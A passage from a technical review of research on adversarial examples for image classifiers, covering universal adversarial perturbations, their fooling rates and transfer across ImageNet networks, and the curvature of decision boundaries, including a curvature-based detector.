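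The second family is Gaussian noise that can vary in strength from pixel to pixel and be correlated between pixels. If its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio becomes $\|w\|_2/\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2$. For equal, independent noise on all pixels, this is again $\sqrt{d}$. The ratio is smaller if the noise is concentrated in the directions the classifier uses, and larger if little of the noise lies in those directions.

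The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ between the random noise a classifier tolerates and an image's distance to the boundary has been interpreted in two ways. The 2016 paper took the distance as given and presented the factor as a "blessing of dimensionality", since it protects classifiers from random noise even when the boundary is very close. Franceschi and colleagues took the tolerated noise as the reference and observed that in high dimensions the minimal perturbation is very short by comparison, which explains why people cannot see it. Both interpretations fit the mathematics, which fixes only the ratio. The ratio does not explain why the boundary is so close to the images, although one later account of adversarial examples starts from the errors that classifiers make in random noise.

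The predictions were least accurate when the noise depended on the picture. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, as a rough model of a camera sensor whose errors grow with brightness, and kept the total amount the same for all pictures. For a typical normal vector and $\varepsilon = 15\%$, VGG-19 should tolerate between $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$ times the minimal perturbation, wherever the white pixels are. Across 30,000 pictures this range was approximately right, but the network could tolerate more than the upper limit on pictures with many white pixels. They suggested that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the direction of the boundary. In that case the normal vector is not random with respect to the noise, although the estimate assumes it is.

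## 2016–2017: one perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, posted in October 2016 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single small perturbation can change the labels of most ImageNet images, including images not used to compute it. An attacker who has such a perturbation only needs to add it to an image, without computing any gradients, whereas a minimal adversarial perturbation has to be computed separately for each image. Random noise can also be reused across images, but it has to be very large to change a label. The team also published their code and ready-made perturbations for ImageNet networks.

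### Definition and algorithm

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of natural images. A perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr\left[\hat{k}(x) \neq \hat{k}(x+v)\right] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for } x \text{ drawn from } \mu .$$

The first constraint limits the size of $v$ to $\xi$ in the chosen norm. The second requires a fooling rate of at least $1 - \delta$, so with $\delta = 0.2$ the perturbation must change the predicted labels of at least 80% of images.

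Nobody can check the second condition on all natural images, so the algorithm works with a sample $X$ of $m$ images:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$. If $x_i + v$ already has a different label from $x_i$, leave $v$ alone and move on.
3. Otherwise, compute the shortest extra push that changes the label, $\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2$ subject to $\hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$.
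4. Add the push to $v$. If the sum is larger than $\xi$, replace it with the nearest vector of permitted size. This operation is called projection.
5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on $X$. If it is below the target, go through the images again.

DeepFool computes the pushes in step 3, at most $m$ per pass. In the ℓ2 norm, projection shrinks the vector to length $\xi$ and keeps its direction. In the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each value to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$.

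The algorithm looks for a perturbation within the size limit, not the shortest one. Its result depends on the order of the images. For GoogLeNet, five different orders produced five perturbations that looked similar but were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Two images in the plane

A two-dimensional example shows how the steps interact. Suppose the first image changes its label when the horizontal component of $v$ reaches 1, and the second when the vertical component reaches 1. Starting from $v = 0$, the smallest perturbations that change the labels are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, respectively. Suppose also that the ℓ2 norm of $v$ is limited to 1.2.

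Processing the first image moves $v$ to $(1, 0)$, which is within the limit and changes that image's label. The second image then requires adding $(0, 1)$, but the sum $(1, 1)$ has length 1.41, which is over the limit. Projection shrinks it to $(0.85, 0.85)$, which no longer changes the first image's label and doesn't change the second's either.

In the second pass, the first image needs a push of 0.15 to the right. The sum is again too long, and projection shortens it to $(0.91, 0.78)$. The second image then needs an upward push, which moves $v$ to $(0.91, 1)$, and projection shortens it to $(0.81, 0.89)$. Further passes change $v$ little. It ends up alternating between about $(0.89, 0.80)$ and $(0.80, 0.89)$, and neither image's label changes.

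No algorithm could fool both images within the limit, because every vector that does so has a length of at least $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. But this algorithm ends each pass with a fooling rate of zero, even though $(1, 0)$ is within the limit and fools one of the images. With a limit of 1.5, it would have succeeded in the first pass.

With thousands of images, a change to the perturbation that fools the classifier on one image can make the perturbation fail on another, so the algorithm goes through the set several times to correct these failures. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues pointed out that these passes are not guaranteed to converge and that running DeepFool on each image makes the method slow. One later remedy, which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* credits to Dai and Shu, sped up convergence and raised the fooling rate by 9% by choosing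 changes that point in a similar direction to the current perturbation instead of the smallest changes.

### Fooling rates on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They limited the perturbation's size to 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm and 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, which are both 4% of an average image's norm (about 50,000 and 250). They chose these limits to make the perturbations nearly invisible, and showed example images as evidence.

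The ℓ∞ limit allows perturbation vectors almost twice as long as the ℓ2 limit does. An ℓ2 norm of 2,000 corresponds to a typical change of about 5 brightness steps per pixel value, while the ℓ∞ limit allows a change of 10 steps in every value.

In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) measured the effect of random noise on the same networks, drawing each value uniformly between −10 and 10. The table compares their figures with the fooling rates of the universal perturbations on the validation images.

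| Network | Random noise, ℓ∞ limit 10 | Universal, ℓ∞ limit 10 | Universal, ℓ2 limit 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Fooling rates were at most 2.4 percentage points higher on the images used to compute the perturbations than on the validation images. The perturbations therefore reflected a property of ImageNet images in general.

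On the four deeper networks, the ℓ2 perturbations did better than the ℓ∞ ones, although the ℓ∞ limit allows longer vectors. This is possibly because the algorithm always computes the shortest pushes in the ℓ2 norm, even when the limit applies to the ℓ∞ norm. Clipping can then spoil a push by changing its direction.

The sample can be much smaller than 10,000 pictures. With 500, the algorithm found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation pictures, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no picture in the sample.

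The fooling rate counts changed labels, whether or not the original label was correct, so it differs from the error rate. CaffeNet mislabels 42.6% of ImageNet pictures without any perturbation, and some of those labels could change to the right one. Its fooling rate of 93.3% guarantees only that at most 6.7% of all pictures keep a correct label. A network that gives every picture the same label would have a fooling rate of zero, and Mopuri and colleagues note that a poor but stable model can do very well on this measure.

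The fooling rate also counts all label changes equally, whether from one breed of dog to another or from a dog to a balloon. It doesn't measure how large a perturbation must be to change a label, so two networks with the same fooling rate at a limit of 10 could differ widely at a limit of 5. Shafahi and colleagues observed that an attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each ImageNet picture often needs an ℓ∞ norm of only 2 to do considerable damage, so a single perturbation for all images has to be larger to have a similar effect.

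### Other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether universal perturbations transfer between networks, as single-image perturbations can. The table's rows list the networks for which they computed the perturbations (ℓ∞ limit 10), and its columns list the networks on which they measured the fooling rates.

| Computed for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
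| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

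A perturbation made for one network fooled the other networks on 52% of pictures on average, and never on less than 39%. Even the weakest combinations were more than three times as effective as the random noise in the previous table. Transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. It was not symmetric, since the VGG-16 perturbation fooled VGG-F on 63.4% of pictures but the VGG-F perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%. All six networks were trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so these figures do not show how well the perturbations would transfer to a network trained on other data.

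Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, independently tried to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. They tested five of the six networks, using publicly available parameters because the original paper had not specified which parameters it used. When they tested each perturbation on the network it was computed for, the fooling rates were 90% for VGG-F, 82% for GoogLeNet, 73% for ResNet-152, 59% for VGG-16 and 54% for VGG-19. The GoogLeNet rate is 3 percentage points above the original, and the others are 4 to 24 points below. Most perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than in the original. The GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 16% of images, about twice the rate for random noise, while the VGG-16 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 60%, slightly more than in the original.

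Kühne and Tödtli had to guess several settings, including the stopping rule and the number of rival classes that DeepFool considers. Testing more classes generally improved the results, but they lacked the computing resources to test all 1,000. Their printed algorithm rescales the whole perturbation, whereas the original clips individual values. If their code also rescales, most pixel values stay below the limit, which would weaken an ℓ∞ perturbation. Their perturbations looked similar to the original ones, and they attributed the differences to configuration details.

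For *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Review*, a 2025 computing project at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Avdovic and Ulbrich ran the algorithm on four newer, compact ImageNet networks. It produced effective perturbations for all four, with fooling rates above 80% when it had enough training pictures.

### Dominant labels

Classifiers assigned the perturbed images to some of the thousand classes more often than to others. Among twelve examples that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues printed for GoogLeNet, "Indian elephant", "African grey" (a parrot) and "macaw" each appeared twice as the new label.

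They drew a graph with one point per class and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if the perturbation caused most images of class $i$ to be classified as $j$. The graph fell into separate groups, and within each group nearly all arrows led to the same class, which they called a dominant label. One group consisted largely of household objects, including pillows, refrigerators, wardrobes, trays and window shades. The algorithm found the dominant labels without being given any target classes.

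Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, so that a perturbation in a fixed direction is likely to move an image into one of them. They did not measure the size of these regions, and a label could instead dominate because its score rises fastest along the perturbation $v$. In a linear classifier with class scores $w_k^\top x$, adding $v$ to any image changes the score of class $k$ by $w_k^\top v$. The class with the largest $w_k^\top v$ gains on all the others, so every image receives that label if $v$ is long enough.

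A universal perturbation can fool more than half of all images when there are many classes. For a linear classifier with two classes of equal size, a single vector can fool at most half, because a push towards one class moves the images already in that class further from the boundary. With a thousand equally common classes, a long enough push towards one of them would change the labels of 99.9% of images, even if the boundaries were flat.

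### Training with universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether training could make a network resist universal perturbations. They computed ten for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more epochs, giving each training image a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten at random. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that changed the label, because the network was more prone to overfitting when they added perturbations at full size.

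They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. It fooled 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7%, and the network's ordinary error rate had risen slightly. A second round, with ten new perturbations and five more epochs, raised the fooling rate to 80.0%. After a third round it was 79%, according to the conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

The poster attributes the failure to the diversity of universal perturbations. A network can learn to withstand perturbations in ten directions and still be vulnerable in others nearly perpendicular to them. The experiment also used a fixed set of perturbations in each round, so they could not adapt as the network learned. Shafahi and colleagues later obtained much better protection on the smaller CIFAR-10 images by updating the perturbation throughout training.

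### Normal vectors in a common subspace

To investigate why one short vector works for so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first compared it with other perturbations on CaffeNet, all scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the validation images, and random noise did so on 10%. They also tried the adversarial perturbation of one randomly chosen image, computed with DeepFool and then with the fast gradient sign method, the sum of the adversarial perturbations of all images in $X$, and the average ImageNet image. The best of these fooled the network on 45%.

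They argued that the decision boundary must have related orientations near different images. If the orientations were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that fools most images. By the laboratory's earlier rule, the noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary. They put this noise length at roughly 20,000 for ImageNet, but the universal perturbation was only a tenth as long.

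As the two-image example suggests, a perturbation that combines pushes in unrelated directions has to be long. Two perpendicular pushes of length 1 need a joint perturbation of length $\sqrt{2}$, and $n$ mutually perpendicular pushes need one of length $\sqrt{n}$. For 85% of the 10,000 pictures in $X$, that length would be about 92 times the distance to the boundary. An estimate of 20,000 for random noise implies that this distance is about 50, so the universal perturbation was only about 40 times as long as a minimal one. A perturbation combining unrelated pushes would also have little effect on new pictures, but the actual universal perturbations worked almost as well on pictures outside $X$.

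For direct evidence, they computed the minimal adversarial perturbation $r(x)$ of each validation picture, which points along the normal vector of the boundary. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[ \frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2} \right].$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how strongly its columns concentrate in particular directions. A linear classifier with two classes has only one normal direction, so $N$ would have only one nonzero singular value. When the columns point in random directions, the singular values fall off slowly. CaffeNet's fell off much faster. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that most normal vectors near natural images lie in a subspace $S$ with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A vector in $S$ is more likely than random noise to have a large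 component along any given normal vector, so it should cross more boundaries. Such a subspace would also explain why a few hundred images are enough, because the algorithm only has to find a limited number of directions.

They tested this by taking the first 100 singular vectors as a basis for $S$ and drawing a random vector of length 2,000 from it. The vector fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, almost four times as many as plain random noise of the same length.

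The result is good evidence that the boundaries near different images have something in common, but it is difficult to interpret further, as a rough calculation shows. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any fixed direction, and this component is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it. If all boundaries were flat and 50 units away, and all their normal vectors lay in $S$, the random vector would change about 40% of labels, close to the measured 38%.

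However, the normal vectors may lie mostly outside $S$. The squares of the singular values add up to the number of pictures, 50,000. The published plot goes no higher than a singular value of 5, so unless it cuts off larger ones, the first 100 directions account for at most $100 \times 25 = 2{,}500$, or 5% of the total. The typical component along a normal vector would then be about 45, and the predicted fooling rate only about 12%. This estimate is rough. Real distances to the boundary vary a great deal, and the same calculation predicts almost no label changes for random noise, which in fact changed 10% of labels. Still, the correlation between normal vectors may not even account for the whole 38%.

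It leaves open the gap between 38% and the algorithm's 85%, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed to the algorithm choosing a particular direction, whereas the test used a random one. A carefully chosen vector should do better than a random one from the same subspace, but this explanation assumes that the universal perturbation lies largely in $S$. They could have checked this by measuring how much of the perturbation lies in $S$, or by running the algorithm with $v$ confined to $S$, but the paper reports neither.

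*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned the explanation into a theorem. Suppose that the boundary is locally flat and at distance 1 from every image, and that its normal vectors all lie in a subspace of dimension $m$. Then there is a vector of length at most $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ (where $e \approx 2.72$) such that, for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of images, either adding or subtracting it changes the label. The proof draws a random vector from the subspace and bounds the probability that its component along a normal vector is too small.

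For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, the normal vectors are differences between weight vectors and span at most $L - 1$ dimensions. In deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the theorem guarantees only a vector 261 times as long as the distance to the boundary, not far below the factor of 388 for random noise. The flat model also lets the attacker choose the perturbation's sign for each image, whereas a universal perturbation has the same sign for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore called correlated normal vectors a partial explanation and attributed the rest to the boundary curving towards many images along shared directions.

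## 2017–2018: the curvature of decision boundaries

By the end of 2016 the EPFL group had found that random slices of the decision boundary looked almost flat, and that one short vector, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on most images. Flat boundaries did not fully explain the second result. In May 2017 the group posted two papers on how the boundary bends. *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, by Fawzi and colleagues, mapped the regions and measured the curvature of their borders. It later appeared at the CVPR conference as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018). *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, used curvature to explain universal perturbations. It appeared at ICLR 2018 as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations: a geometric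 perspective*.

### Connected regions

A deep network can divide the input space into an enormous number of linear pieces, so the points that share a label could form thousands of separate regions. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as small pockets scattered throughout the space. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether regions with the same label are connected by looking for paths between pairs of points along which the label never changes.

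Their algorithm first takes the midpoint between the two points. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm moves it by the shortest perturbation that restores the right one. It then checks the two straight segments that join the midpoint to the ends, and if any point on them has a different label, it applies the same procedure to each segment. They ran it on CaffeNet with 1,000 pairs in each of three scenarios:

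- two ImageNet validation images with the same predicted label;
- a validation image and an image with a different label, perturbed so that the network gives it the first image's label;
- a validation image and a picture of pure random noise, perturbed in the same way.

The algorithm found a path for every pair. For example, the network's "puma" region connects photographs of pumas to a perturbed picture of something else and to perturbed noise. Results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were similar.

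Fawzi and colleagues found a path in all 1,000 attempts in each scenario, which puts the share of unconnected pairs below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, assuming the paths are valid. They could check the paths only at sample points, spaced at a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images. In the 2017 version, they state that a path always exists. In the 2018 version, they say only that the evidence "hints" at this and acknowledge that the boundary could wind between neighbouring sample points. The test would also miss any small disconnected region that contains no natural images and that targeted perturbations do not reach.

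The paths had about ten intermediate points on average but were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path of that length can stray from the line by at most 0.7% of the distance between its ends, so the detours are about as small as adversarial perturbations. The regions may therefore be connected partly because the classifiers are vulnerable to such perturbations. If a tiny perturbation can give almost any point almost any label, it can easily return a path that leaves its region.

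The regions are not convex, however. A random point on the line between two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time. Random mixtures of five or more such images usually had a different label.

### Measuring how a boundary bends

Let $z = x + r(x)$ be the boundary point nearest to an image $x$. Let $F$ now be the rival class's score minus the score of the image's own class, so $F$ is negative at the image, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. The gradient $\nabla F(z)$ then points away from the image. The Hessian $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 F / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point.

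A plane through $z$ that contains the normal vector and a direction $v$ along the boundary cuts the boundary in a curve, called a normal section. Its curvature at $z$ is

$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^\top H_F\, v}{\|v\|_2^2\, \|\nabla F(z)\|_2} .$$

A step of length $t$ from $z$ in the direction $v$ changes $F$ by about $\tfrac{1}{2} t^2\, v^\top H_F v / \|v\|_2^2$. Getting back to $F = 0$ requires a move of $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2$ along the normal. This move is towards the image if $\kappa$ is positive, so the boundary bends towards the image when $\kappa$ is positive and away from it when $\kappa$ is negative.

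Suppose the image lies inside a disc of radius 5, 1 unit from the edge and 4 units from the centre. With $F(x) = \|x\|_2^2 - 25$, the Hessian is twice the identity matrix and the gradient at the edge has length 10, so the curvature is $2/10 = 1/5$, the inverse of the radius. A step of 3 units perpendicular to the shortest way out puts the image $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ units from the centre, which is on the edge. If the boundary were flat, or bent away from the image, no perpendicular step would reach it.

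In $d$ dimensions, a boundary point has $d - 1$ principal curvatures. They are the eigenvalues of $P H_F P / \|\nabla F(z)\|_2$ that belong to directions along the boundary, where $P$ removes a vector's component along the normal. The corresponding eigenvectors, the principal directions, are perpendicular to each other. The curvature in any other direction along the boundary is an average of the principal curvatures, weighted by the squares of that direction's components along the principal directions.

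The definition assumes that $F$ has second derivatives. On the boundary of a piecewise linear network such as VGG-19, the exact curvature is zero except at the ridges, where it is undefined. A useful measure of curvature for such a network has to describe how the boundary bends over a small distance, for example by using the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. Its value can depend on the distance chosen.

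### Mostly flat, with a few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues computed the principal curvatures of LeNet's and Network in Network's decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so there are 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. The large majority were close to zero. Among the rest, negative curvatures outweighed positive ones, so the average was below zero. Fawzi and colleagues found the same asymmetry with other images, networks and datasets. Researchers measured such curvature profiles again in 2026.

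They then asked whether the boundary is curved in the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved principal directions for 100 training images in a matrix and took the singular vectors with the largest singular values, $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, as candidates for shared curved directions. Near 1,000 new images, they compared the curvature along each $u_i$ with the average along random directions, ignoring sign in both cases. For LeNet, 100 images were enough to find shared directions, since the boundary near the new images was much more curved along the first of these vectors than along random ones.

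When drawn as pictures, the first shared directions look like Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a particular position and orientation. Researchers later disagreed about whether networks also use these directions to recognise objects.

Fawzi and colleagues linked the shared directions to robustness with two tests. They let $S$ be the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions, and added random noise to the images, either inside $S$ or perpendicular to it. LeNet's labels changed much more often when the noise was inside $S$. They also measured what fraction of the length of different perturbations lies in $S$:

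| Perturbation | LeNet | Network in Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimal adversarial perturbation (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Image gradient | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random noise is expected, since $\sqrt{200/3{,}072}$ is about 0.25. Adversarial perturbations lie in $S$ to a much greater extent, though not entirely. For LeNet, the part in $S$ accounts for $0.64^2$, or 41%, of the squared length. The difference between two images lies almost completely outside $S$, which fits the finding that nearly straight paths connect images with the same label. The image gradient measures how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and adding a small multiple of it to an image nearly amounts to shifting the image slightly. Its small component in $S$ is consistent with the networks' tolerance of small shifts.

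The noise test shows that the curved directions and the directions of adversarial perturbations overlap, but not that curvature causes the sensitivity. If the boundary were flat and the normal vector had 0.64 of its length in $S$, random noise in $S$ would have a typical component along the normal of $0.64/\sqrt{200}$, or 4.5% of the noise's length. For noise outside $S$, the figure would be $0.77/\sqrt{2{,}872}$, or 1.4%. Noise in $S$ would therefore be about three times as effective even with no curvature.

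### Detecting perturbed images

The bias towards negative curvature gave Fawzi and colleagues a way to detect adversarial examples. A minimal perturbation moves an image just across the boundary, so its nearest boundary point barely changes. Because the curvature's sign reverses when measured from the other side, the average curvature should be negative for an original image and positive for a perturbed one.

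On CIFAR-10, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of original and 96% of perturbed images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for Network in Network. (The paper's table has the signs the wrong way round, as a comparison with its text and its detection rule shows.)

Computing all 150,527 principal curvatures is not practical for an ImageNet image. But the average curvature equals the expected value of $v^\top G v$ for a random unit vector $v$, up to a factor very close to 1, where $G = P H_F P / \|\nabla F\|_2$. A few random vectors are enough for an estimate, and each requires only the product $Gv$, not the whole matrix $G$. To save more time, Fawzi and colleagues evaluated $G$ at the image itself instead of the nearest boundary point. They averaged the result over the boundaries with all other classes and flagged an image as perturbed when the average exceeded a threshold. For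 a flagged image, they guessed that the original label was the class whose boundary had the highest positive curvature.

On GoogLeNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate with the best threshold. It did better than SafetyNet, a detector that Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth had recently proposed. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original labels of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. Unlike most detectors of the time, it did not need training on perturbed images.

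All the perturbations in these tests came from DeepFool, which stops just beyond the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations for GoogLeNet by 2 and by 5, the detector became less accurate, because it depends on the shape of the boundary close to the image. They proposed combining it with other detectors, which work better on larger perturbations. But an attacker could easily lengthen the perturbations, since by DeepFool's estimate for GoogLeNet, one five times as long still has less than 1% of the image's norm.

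The paper did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and searches for perturbations that fool both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen other defences from leading conferences with attacks adapted to each one, even though their designers had tried to test them this way. The curvature detector does not appear to have undergone a comparable test, so its accuracy against an attacker who adapts to it is unknown.

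### Universal perturbations and flat boundaries

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed universal perturbations to correlations among the normal vectors of the decision boundary, but left the theory for later. The May 2017 paper provided that theory, using two models of the boundary, one flat and one curved. Both models assume, for simplicity, that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary.

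The flat model is the basis of the theorem described earlier, about a vector that changes an image's label when one either adds or subtracts it. In the full version, the normal vectors do not have to lie entirely in the $m$-dimensional subspace, as long as at least a fraction $1 - \xi$ of each one's length does. The bound on the vector's length is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta(1 - \xi)} ,$$

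where $1 - \delta$ is again the share of images fooled. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes ($m = 999$, $\xi = 0$) and a share of 80%, this gives about 260 boundary distances, against 388 for typical random noise in an ImageNet picture.

These two numbers make the flat model look weaker than it is, because a random vector in the full input space must be longer than 388 to fool 80% of images. The component of a random vector along a fixed direction is approximately normally distributed. The vector must have length $\sqrt{m}/0.253$ for the absolute value of this component to reach 1 in 80% of cases. That length is 125 in the subspace of 999 dimensions and about 1,530 in the full input space. Correlation among the normals to the decision boundary therefore makes random vectors about twelve times as effective, and the theorem's bound is about twice the necessary length.

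Even so, the flat model does not explain the measurements. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet was only about 40 times as long as a minimal one, a third of the more exact figure of 125. The normal vectors of deep networks also span more dimensions than there are classes. If they span $m = 5{,}000$ dimensions, the theorem's bound rises to 583 and the more exact figure to 280.

A random vector from the normals' subspace fooled the classifier on 38% of images, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation. The 2016 paper attributed this gap to the algorithm's choice of direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019), uses it as evidence that the flat model is incomplete, and the experiment is consistent with both interpretations.

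### Universal perturbations and curved boundaries

The curved model replaces the flat boundary with a quadratic one. Within a distance $\rho$ of the image, a perturbation $v$ changes the label whenever

$$(v - r)^\top H_z (v - r) + \alpha\, r^\top (v - r) \ge 0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|\nabla F(z)\|_2}{\|r\|_2} ,$$

where $r$ is the minimal perturbation and $H_z$ the Hessian of $F$ at the boundary point $z$. This is the inequality in the proof. The definition of the model in the paper has $\le 0$ instead, and so does the thesis, but that cannot be right. With $v = 0$ and a gently curved boundary, the left side is negative, so the label would have to change without any perturbation.

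The theorem assumes that there is a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ in which the boundary bends towards nearly every image. More precisely, for a random direction $v$ in $S$, with a probability of at least $1 - \beta$, the curvature must be at least $\kappa$ in every direction of the plane spanned by $r$ and $v$. Under these conditions, there is a single vector of length at most

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\kappa^{-1} + \kappa^{-1/2}$$

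that changes the labels of at least a fraction $1 - \delta - \beta$ of images. No choice of sign for each image is necessary, and the normal vectors need not have anything in common.

The proof draws a random vector of length $\rho$ from $S$. With $v$ now denoting its direction, the model's inequality holds if

$$\rho(1 - 2\kappa)\, v^\top r + \kappa\rho^2 + \kappa - 1 \ge 0 .$$

The first term is positive or negative depending on whether the vector points towards or away from the nearest boundary point. In a large subspace it is usually small, of order $\rho/\sqrt{m}$ at most. The second term comes from the curvature, is always positive and grows with the square of the vector's length. For a long enough vector, it outweighs the rest for most images. Since a random vector from $S$ fools the classifier on at least a fraction $1 - \delta - \beta$ of images on average, at least one vector in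 $S$ must do so.

The first term of $\rho$ allows for vectors that point partly away from the curved boundary, and the second is roughly the sideways step needed to reach it. For the disc of radius 5, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the second term is 3.2, slightly more than the exact step of 3. (The disc's curvature is 0.2, but the model omits the factor ½ that belongs in front of the Hessian in a second-order approximation. As a result, $\kappa$ in the theorem corresponds to a radius of $1/(2\kappa)$, not $1/\kappa$ as the paper's illustration suggests.) With $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the whole bound is 5.3, compared with 82 from the flat-boundary theorem for a subspace of the same size.

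Real boundaries are much less curved than this disc. To guarantee a universal perturbation as short as CaffeNet's (40 boundary distances) with a fooling rate of 85%, the theorem requires a $\kappa$ of about 0.008 if $m = 100$ and $\beta = 0$, which corresponds to a disc with a radius of 63 boundary distances. If the normal vectors were perpendicular to $S$, the first term of the bound would be unnecessary and a radius of about 800 would be enough.

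The paper does not establish whether the boundaries of real networks are curved this strongly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature in such a subspace, but they did not divide by the gradient's length or account for the distance to the boundary, so their values cannot be used in the theorem. They also averaged over random directions in the subspace, whereas the theorem requires a minimum curvature in almost all of them. The theorem shows how curvature can produce universal perturbations, but the evidence that it does so in practice comes from the experiments.

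### Random vectors from the curved subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the subspace, which they called $S_c$, using 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They computed the Hessian at the boundary point nearest each image, removed the part along the normal vector and averaged the results. The first $m$ eigenvectors of the average span $S_c$. For LeNet, the average curvature in $S_c$ near 1,000 validation images was clearly positive as long as $m$ was small.

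The proof suggests that a random vector from $S_c$ should already be a universal perturbation. They tested this with vectors a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool LeNet on most images. When $m$ was small, these vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to find a perturbation that did about as well, whereas they computed $S_c$ from 100. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of normal vectors fooled the network less often.

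The 85% rate is hard to explain with flat boundaries. If an image has only one flat boundary nearby, at most one of $v$ and $-v$ can cross it, and both are equally likely to be drawn, so random vectors would fool at most half of the images on average. Both $v$ and $-v$ can cross a boundary that bends around the image. Flat boundaries with several classes on different sides of the image could also push the rate above half, so the rate alone does not prove that curvature is responsible. But $S_c$ outperformed the normals, which makes curvature the more likely explanation, at least for this small network.

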